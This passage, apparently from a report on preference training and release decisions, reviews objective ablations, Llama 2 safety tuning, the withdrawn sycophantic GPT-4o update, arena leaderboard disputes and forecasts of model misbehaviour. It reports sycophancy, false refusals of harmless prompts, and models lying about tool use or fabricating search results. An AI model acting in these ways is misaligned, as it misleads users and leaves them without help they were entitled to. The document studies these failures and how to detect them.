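| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

The ranking of the training methods almost reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. SimPO goes from last to first and supervised fine-tuning from first to last. This ranking leaves out a version of GRPO that beat all the other methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 58.0%, because Li did not run it on the larger models.

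The marking rule accounts for part of the reversal. These figures count an answer only if it appears in the required format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 10.7% by this rule but 62.9% when the marking software searches the whole reply for the answer. Under the looser rule, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, SimPO is fourth of the five with 81.0%, and supervised fine-tuning is still last.

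Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and the smaller ones by adjusting all their weights. At 3 billion parameters, the two methods gave similar results, differing by 1.6 points for DPO and less for the others tested. This makes LoRA an unlikely cause of the reversal, but Li had no 7-billion-parameter run without it. Li also repaired the seeds only at 1.5 and 3 billion, so the noise at 7 billion is unknown.

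All of these results concern mathematical accuracy. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five objectives was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Li did not measure whether people preferred the replies or whether the replies were safe, so the experiment doesn't show which objective would win an arena vote or pass a safety gate.

### Preference gains outside the training domain

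Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, did use preference as an outcome. In their summarisation experiment, they trained policies on preferences from Reddit posts (the source domain) and tested them on news articles (the target domain). A judge model, GPT-5-nano, compared each summary with a human-written one. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The model in the first row had only supervised fine-tuning on Reddit, and those in the other rows then had preference training on Reddit as well.

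| Objective | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

On Reddit, DPO is 46 points ahead of PPO, but on news it is slightly behind. A developer who ran this ablation only on prompts like those in the training data would expect a large advantage that doesn't carry over to news. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO specialises because it trains repeatedly on a fixed set of preferences, while GRPO and PPO score new replies as the policy changes. They attribute part of PPO's odd pattern to unstable training. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. When the same DPO recipe was applied to OLMo-3-7B, the gap between domains was only 1 point, but the model won just 41% of comparisons on Reddit.

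The choice of target-domain data mattered more than the objective. In pseudo-labelling, a larger model wrote replies to target prompts, and these were treated as preferred to the original human replies. This raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%, but the summaries also became monotonous. About 10% followed a single template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of those from models trained on Reddit. The judge saw one summary at a time next to its reference, and each was fluent by itself, so the win rate did not reflect the repetition.

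Giving the judge more specific instructions also changed the measured gain. In another experiment, models trained on answers about engineering answered questions about cooking. With the judge's ordinary instructions, pseudo-labelled DPO beat DPO trained only on engineering by 14 points (75.5% against 61.5%). When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong domain's style, the difference grew to 21 points.

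### Objectives that trade one quality for another

Developers sometimes add a term to the objective to protect something the reward model doesn't measure. An early example comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers found that PPO training made the model worse on public language tests, and in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) they added a term for ordinary text prediction:

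objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(pretraining text).

The first average is the reward with its usual KL penalty, where π_SFT is the model before reinforcement learning. The added term, weighted by γ, rewards the policy for still predicting the kind of text it saw in pretraining.

The term made little difference to which replies the labellers preferred. On prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3, the larger models trained with it did slightly worse. The term was meant to preserve skills that the comparison prompts hardly tested, so a win rate would have given no reason to include it. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), too large a coefficient on the term limited gains in reward-model score, while one that was too small did little to preserve skills.

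For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of their roughly 100,000 safety examples. They scored each version with their own safety and helpfulness reward models. More safety data raised the average safety score and gradually removed the lowest-scoring replies, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

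Models trained with more safety data wrongly declined harmless requests more often, which the two averages did not show. The researchers had noticed more cautious answers when they talked to the models, so they trained a classifier to detect these false refusals. The false-refusal rate on the helpfulness prompts stayed near 0.05% even with all the safety data, but it was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

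Failures this rare barely change an average helpfulness score. The borderline prompts exposed the problem because the researchers wrote them to do so. The right amount of safety data also depends on the model. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter version needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter version to reach comparable safety.

The wording of the safety examples matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests fixed and compared replies that gave a stock refusal followed by an explanation with replies that gave only the explanation. With 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, Llama-3.1-8B trained on explanations alone answered 71% of the harmless but alarming prompts in one benchmark, up from 39% with the stock refusal included. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test but rose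 from 2% to 6% on another. For Mistral-7B, compliance rose from 1% to 4% and from 0% to 6%. Kim and Kim call the safety results comparable, but a developer whose release criterion allows at most 3% harmful compliance on each test would accept the models trained with the stock refusal and reject those trained without it.

### Replacing refusals with safe partial answers

OpenAI ran a larger ablation of a safety objective while developing GPT-5. Its older models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead rewarded each reply with

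reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for information that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Detailed dangerous instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, and a safe general overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. Since the helpfulness score also credits useful alternatives and explanations, the policy can earn a good reward without complying.

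The two models in the controlled comparison had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Their entire safety methods differed, including the example replies used for fine-tuning and the reward, so the result can't be attributed to the multiplication alone.

Yuan and colleagues first used a reasoning model to grade replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. On malicious requests, the new method raised scores by more than 1 point on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4. This gain was largely a result of how the scale was defined. A plain refusal scored 1, safety education 2 and suitable alternatives 3, and the new method trained the model to give explanations and alternatives instead of plain refusals.

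Human reviewers provided a better check because they did not see OpenAI's safety policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The share of clearly unsafe replies fell by a third. However, the automatic grader had found a small decline in safety on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the failures there were less severe. The new model would have passed a release test based on average safety, and the average would not have shown that decline.

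### Scoring an ablation with its own training reward

If an ablation is judged by the same reward used in training, its result is partly determined in advance. InstructGPT's objective adds a pretraining term, weighted by γ, to the average penalised reward, J. With γ = 0, training maximises J alone, so no policy trained with γ above 0 can have a higher J than the best policy for that objective. If both runs come close to their optimum, comparing them by J will therefore favour leaving the pretraining term out, however useful it is.

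Suppose a first policy has J = 2.0 and a text-prediction score of −3.0, and a second has J = 1.9 and a score of −2.5. Training with γ = 0 selects the first. With γ = 1, the totals are −1.0 and −0.6, so training selects the second. An ablation scored only by J would show a loss of 0.1 from adding the text-prediction term and omit the gain of 0.5 in text prediction.

The same reasoning applies to any penalty for length, flattery or risk that developers add to a reward. The training reward can show how much reward is lost by adding the penalty, but judging whether the penalty is worth that loss requires a measure that wasn't optimised in training, with or without the penalty, and that doesn't share the fault the penalty is meant to correct.

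### Changes that work differently together

Most ablations change one thing at a time, but a release candidate usually contains several changes. Karouzos and colleagues tested enough combinations of changes on Llama-3.1-8B to show why their effects can't simply be added. All four versions below began with supervised fine-tuning on news.

| Further training on Reddit | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
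|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.2% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 56.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 91.9% | 65.6% |

On Reddit, the two stages add 1.0 and 1.6 points separately but 25.7 together, so a developer who tested each alone might have dropped both. The combined gain is probably larger because DPO works better once the policy already writes replies similar to those in the preference pairs. The published scores don't include the spread across seeds, but Li's standard deviations suggest that noise of a few points is normal, and the difference between the separate and combined gains is much larger.

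Interactions can also make a model less safe. Karouzos and colleagues first fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on pseudo-labelled replies, after which a moderation system passed 95.6% of its replies in the target domain. Adding DPO on the same data reduced this to 63.1%. The rate stayed above 95% with KTO or ORPO, and with DPO when the starting model was Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the fine-tuning data nor DPO was unsafe in general, so testing each separately on Llama would not have revealed the problem with combining them on OLMo.

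Testing every combination of five optional changes requires 32 versions, or 160 training runs with five seeds each. It is cheaper to train the complete candidate and five versions that each leave out one change, which shows what each change contributes when the others are present. Release tests have to use the complete candidate, because good results for each change don't establish that the combination is safe, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

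## Releases decided with preference scores

Unlike a controlled experiment, a decision about a particular model depends on cost, deadlines and how its developers weigh conflicting results. Meta's account of Llama 2 and OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025 describe such decisions in some detail. Disputes over public arena ratings also provide evidence, because developers use these ratings to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the one they release.

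### How Meta chose between versions of Llama 2

Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train five successive versions of its chat model, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained better reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, as the data grew. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, picked the better of two replies from different variants of the model, and rated how much better it was.

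At each stage, Meta had several candidates trained in different ways. To pick the best, it first compared how much each one raised the score on the latest reward models, which *Llama 2* explains was cheaper and faster than human evaluation. Human raters later checked only the major versions, so a candidate that the reward models underrated would probably never have reached them.

To guard against overoptimisation, Meta's researchers also scored candidates with a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. A gap between its scores and those of the main reward models would have suggested overoptimisation, but they found none. They suggest that updating the models in rounds helped prevent this, which fits Gao and colleagues' calculation that retraining a reward model delays overoptimisation. However, Meta had also trained its main reward models partly on public datasets,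 so the scorers probably shared some errors, which weakens the check.

Meta also had people compare the new version with the previous one. It drew replies from both when collecting the next batch of comparisons, so the check needed no extra annotation. This comes close to a no-regression gate based on human preference, and the annotators' new prompts made it harder for a version to do well just by suiting a fixed test set.

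Even so, RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming verse, although the models were improving overall. Meta's researchers noticed this by examining its replies. An average score over all prompts would hardly have changed if a few poems got worse. The researchers had trained each version only on replies from the version before it. From then on they added the best replies from all earlier versions, and they report that this solved the problem, though they give no figures.

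### Clear differences and close ones

Meta tested whether the scores were meaningful for single replies by asking three annotators to rate replies on a seven-point scale and comparing their ratings with the reward models' scores. The two agreed well overall, and Meta concluded that it could use the scores for single replies even though it had trained the reward models on pairs. The training loss doesn't guarantee this, because adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. These constants evidently varied too little between prompts to hide the overall agreement. But that agreement doesn't show how many bad replies score above a given value, which a developer has to know to set a minimum score.

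Meta also measured how often its reward models picked the same reply as the annotators, and grouped the results by how strongly the annotators preferred that reply. It used 1,000 comparisons held out from each batch.

| Reward model | Comparisons about | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
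| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

The helpfulness model picked the reply annotators preferred 80.7% of the time when they found it significantly more helpful, but did little better than guessing when they saw a negligible difference. People also agree less with each other on close pairs, so some of the apparent errors are differences of opinion. Meta argues that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the chat model.

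Close pairs matter more in release decisions than in training, because two successive versions of a model often write similar replies. If people prefer the new version in 55% of comparisons, a reward model with 80.7% agreement will measure a win rate of 53.1%, provided its errors aren't biased towards either version. With 54.7% agreement, the measured win rate will be 50.5%, and the developer will need about 43 times as many comparisons to detect the gain. Meta's method was therefore best suited to finding large improvements and could easily have missed a small decline or mistaken it for noise.

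*Llama 2* also claims that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. Later PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues give this little support, since reward models with similar or higher accuracy sometimes produced worse policies.

### A safety cut-off inside training

Meta's reinforcement learning had to combine the helpfulness and safety scores into one reward. With safety scores between 0 and 1, the rule was:

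- use the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15;
- otherwise use the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe (the precision), and this cut-off caught 55% of all the unsafe replies (the recall). For every 100 unsafe replies, it therefore misses 45 and wrongly flags about 7 safe ones.

This cut-off helped determine which score was used as the reward during training, rather than whether a model was released. Missing 45 unsafe replies is less serious in that role, since replies to tagged prompts received the safety score whether or not it fell below 0.15. The cut-off mattered only for untagged prompts, where an unsafe reply that scored 0.2 was rewarded for helpfulness with no penalty for harm.

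The cut-off's precision also changes with the share of unsafe replies, which would matter to a developer who used it to certify a finished model. In Meta's safety preference data, both replies were unsafe in 35% of pairs and one was unsafe in 18%, so 44% of all replies were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 127 safe replies for every 100 unsafe ones, and the cut-off wrongly flagged 5.3% of the safe replies.

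A finished model might give 100 unsafe replies in 10,000. At the same error rates, the cut-off would catch 55 of them but also flag about 529 of the 9,900 safe replies, so only 9% of the flagged replies would be unsafe, compared with 89% in the test. The total share of flagged replies would also be a poor release criterion, because it would be 5.8% for this model and only 6.3% for one that gave unsafe replies twice as often.

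Safe replies to everyday questions are probably easier to recognise than safe replies to deliberately difficult prompts, so the false-alarm rate in actual use may be lower. A developer can find out only by having people label a sample of the candidate's own replies. The sample has to include some replies that scored above the cut-off, because any unsafe replies the reward model missed would be among those.

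### Three verdicts on one model

Meta compared its Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT, first using its own reward models. After RLHF-V3, Llama 2 scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. Because those reward models might be biased towards a policy trained on their scores, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. The latest version's lead was then smaller, but its win rate was still above 60%. People also compared the 70-billion-parameter version with ChatGPT on helpfulness. They preferred Llama 2 in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. Excluding ties, Llama 2's win rate was 52.6%.

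The more closely a judge was connected with the model's training, the better the model looked. If Meta had required a 55% win rate over ChatGPT, the candidate would have passed with both automatic judges and failed with human raters. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, since the automatic judges saw 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, while people saw about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. The human result is also limited, because its prompts included no coding or reasoning and raters often disagreed. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, and were near the lower end for closely matched models such as these two.

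For safety, Meta relied more on direct human checks. Three raters graded every reply to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Meta counted a violation if at least two of them found one. Agreement between raters on Llama 2's replies averaged 0.92. The violation rate still had to be read alongside the length and helpfulness of the replies. Falcon, a rival model, had a rate similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, but its replies were typically only a sentence or two long, which left less room for unsafe content. Raters often found them unhelpful, and Falcon averaged 3.88 on the five-point scale for safety and helpfulness, compared with 4.45 for Llama 2.

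More than 350 people also tried to make the models misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. On the 7-billion-parameter version, successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta then repeated attacks that had worked on earlier models. New candidates resisted about 90% of them on average, but Meta had also used these attacks in training, so the figure is a poor guide to how the models would handle new ones.

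In the paper's clearest release decision, Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it enough. In human comparisons, that version had already beaten two open models of similar size, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B, more than 75% of the time, but Meta did not treat these preference results as a substitute for more red-teaming.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

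OpenAI faced a different conflict when a model did well in tests but its own staff had vague doubts about it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Staff often tested many small changes separately and combined them into one candidate. They then ran offline tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, while experienced colleagues talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Safety tests could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between paired replies and usage patterns with those for the current model.

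The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well in offline tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery of or agreement with users. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. In deciding on the release, OpenAI followed the favourable measurements rather than the testers' impressions.

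The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to release the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
- On Monday 28 April, it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

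Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI could check directly which tests it had run, what its testers had told it, and why it had gone ahead. But it was describing its own mistake, and it gave no test scores that would let outsiders judge how favourable the results were. Its account is still more credible than one that excused the company, because it admits that the testers were right and the decision was wrong.

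The causes are less certain. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account of 2 May, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the thumbs ratings probably contributed, because users can prefer agreeable replies. Memory sometimes made the effect worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account doesn't describe retraining the model with any one change removed, so it doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

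An invented example shows how the suspected mechanism could work. An honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal, and a flattering one scores 0.4. On each of two new signals, the honest reply scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the developer adds one new signal with a weight of 0.25, the honest reply still leads by 0.65 to 0.525. If the developer adds both, each with that weight, the main signal's weight falls to 0.5 and the flattering reply leads by 0.65 to 0.60. A developer who tested each addition separately would have approved both, because neither changes the ranking on its own.

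The A/B test had another weakness that doesn't depend on the exact cause. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge it. A model that gains approval by flattering people will do well in both training and testing. Because the test involved new users, OpenAI could use their votes to check whether the model also pleased people whose ratings it hadn't trained on, but not whether it pleased them for the wrong reasons. Asking users to choose between paired replies has the same weakness if they prefer flattery.

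Feedback after the full release helped expose the problem, but OpenAI doesn't explain why earlier feedback didn't. Many more people were using the model by then, and they could say in words what bothered them, whereas the A/B test looked at aggregate measures such as thumbs ratings. Users can also describe faults in writing that the developer had no category for.

### A rule for overruling the score

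In response, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on indirect measures or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

Under the new rule, an unexplained doubt about a model can stop its release even if users prefer the model. Previously, a favourable preference score could outweigh such a doubt. The rule has no numerical threshold, so people with the authority to use it must decide how strong a doubt justifies a delay when the measurements are good and colleagues want to launch.

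Letting testers' doubts block a release will also stop some updates that were fine. People who spend hours testing models probably often feel that something is off, and OpenAI doesn't report how many earlier updates had raised similar doubts without causing trouble. One remedy is to treat a doubt as a reason to test further. In April 2025, when testers felt the model was "slightly off", OpenAI could have used a few hundred prompts in which users stated false beliefs or described rash plans to measure how often the model agreed when it shouldn't have. Developers could also record every tester's doubts before launch and check them against later complaints to learn whose doubts deserve the most weight.

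### Private variants on a public leaderboard

OpenAI ran its A/B test out of public view. Chatbot Arena publishes its ratings, but developers have been able to test private versions there before announcing a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), an audit covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models, found 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose language models compete on the leaderboard.

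A developer who tests many versions and releases the one with the highest rating is applying best-of-n selection to whole models. To show the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this 17-point gap corresponds to a 52% win rate for the higher-rated copy. In another test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

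LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes several of the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores agree within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't address the concern about selection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores can gain several places without improving the model.

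The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions but about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two sides also seem to be measuring different things. Part of the simulated gain was real because the versions differed in true quality, while LMArena's figure covers only the inflation that disappears as new votes arrive.

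New votes will correct a lucky rating, but they won't remove an advantage gained by suiting arena voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues tested this indirectly by fine-tuning a model on different mixtures of arena data and other data. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of arena-like prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena notes that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters, so the gain may not carry over to LMArena's own ratings. Even so, the model's score on a preference metric more than doubled with limited benefits on other tasks.

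They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. LMArena agreed to state the policy more explicitly. It will also mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel. A developer can use the same safeguard internally by retesting the winning candidate on new comparisons and ignoring the score used to select it.

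### The Llama 4 arena entry

Retesting works only if the tested model is the one users will receive. Meta's announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd*, reported an arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version differed from the Maverick model that Meta released for download the same day. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

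Users soon noticed that the public model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen in the arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that several testers found large differences in performance between the arena and other platforms, even with Meta's recommended settings.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

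Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The article also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

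The 1417 arena rating may have accurately measured what voters thought of the experimental version of Maverick, but it gave customers little idea of how people would rate the version they could download. Meta's announcement used the rating to advertise Maverick, not to explain why Meta had released it, so the case is better evidence of how developers present scores than of how they make release decisions. The same mistake can still occur inside a company if staff test one checkpoint and deploy another, or change the model's standing instructions after the tests.

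When Singh and colleagues' paper appeared, LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because the reply did not address the main problem, which is that a developer can test dozens of versions and keep the lower scores private. The safeguard had also failed a few weeks earlier, when Meta publicised the score of a Llama 4 version it had not released.

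### What each measure missed

The failures differ in kind, and so do the checks that revealed them.

| Case | Measure trusted | What it missed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, RLHF-V3 | Reward-model scores | Worse rhyming verse | Researchers examining replies during development |
| Llama 2 against ChatGPT | Win rate from Meta's reward models | How evenly people rated the two models | Human comparisons |
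| GPT-4o update | Offline tests and users' approval in an A/B test | Excessive agreement with users | Feedback and monitoring in the first three days |
| Private arena variants | Highest rating among several versions | The part of the rating due to chance | Identical copies with different scores |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Rating of a customised version | How the public version would perform | Users of the public version, then a new arena test |

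More human votes would have helped in only some of these cases. They would have corrected the reward models' scores for Llama 2 and reduced the noise in the arena ratings. They would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, since the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI needed to test for something else, such as whether the model agreed with users when they were wrong.

The cases can't show how often release decisions based on preference scores are wrong. Most of them became public because something went wrong, and a developer who wrongly holds back a good model has little reason to announce it. Successful releases also don't prove that the scores behind them were sound, because other tests may have caught the bad candidates.

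The harm from a false pass depended partly on how the developer distributed the model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and could return all its users to the previous version in about a day. Meta can't reverse a release this way once it has published a model's weights, because people can keep using their copies. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore needs stronger evidence before release than one who can withdraw the model, even if their models have the same preference score.

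## How well pre-release tests predict deployed behaviour

A developer can test a release gate most directly by writing down a forecast before release and checking it afterwards. OpenAI had no forecast of sycophancy for its April 2025 GPT-4o update and recognised the problem only after the full release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has since developed to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT.

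### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
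4. The developer fixes the list of misbehaviours and writes instructions for a judge model to detect each one. The share of replies that the judge model flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same judge model with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and it excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of the models' use.

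The judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The other forecast assumed that every rate would be the same as for the previous model.

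### Predicting the direction of change

Nine categories over three successive releases give 27 changes in the rate of misbehaviour. The rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

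Much of the gap between the two methods comes from predictions about extremism. No model gave an extremist reply to the challenging prompts, so that test showed no change at any of the three releases and was counted as wrong each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The three wrong predictions still matter, because a test on which every model scores zero can't predict a rise. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

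The 92% figure also depends on hindsight, because before release a developer knows only which changes the simulation forecasts, not which rates will change by 1.5-fold. In the published rates for the nine categories, the simulation forecast a change that large in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. A large forecast rise is therefore a good reason to investigate a candidate.

### Predicting the rate

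The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
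| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation clearly indicated that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear. Instead, the rate tripled, to 21 times the predicted level.

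Overall, the simulation did not predict demonstrably better than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, made up of 8 of the 11 that changed at least 1.5-fold and only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a scoring rule that penalises a forecast more the less probable it makes the observed count. The simulation's average on that rule was slightly worse (p = 0.66), though this doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

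A forecast of no change is hard to beat on accuracy when most rates barely move. But it can't be used to screen candidates for regressions, because it predicts none for every candidate. The simulation can flag possible regressions.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. A forecast can correlate this well without predicting any change between releases, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay so. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse the previous model's rates.

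The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts showed no significant advantage over either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The final comparison with the challenging prompts has p = 0.047, but the team does not call it confirmatory because it had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

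### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies within its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations matched actual use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. That difference explained most of the worst errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much it helped.

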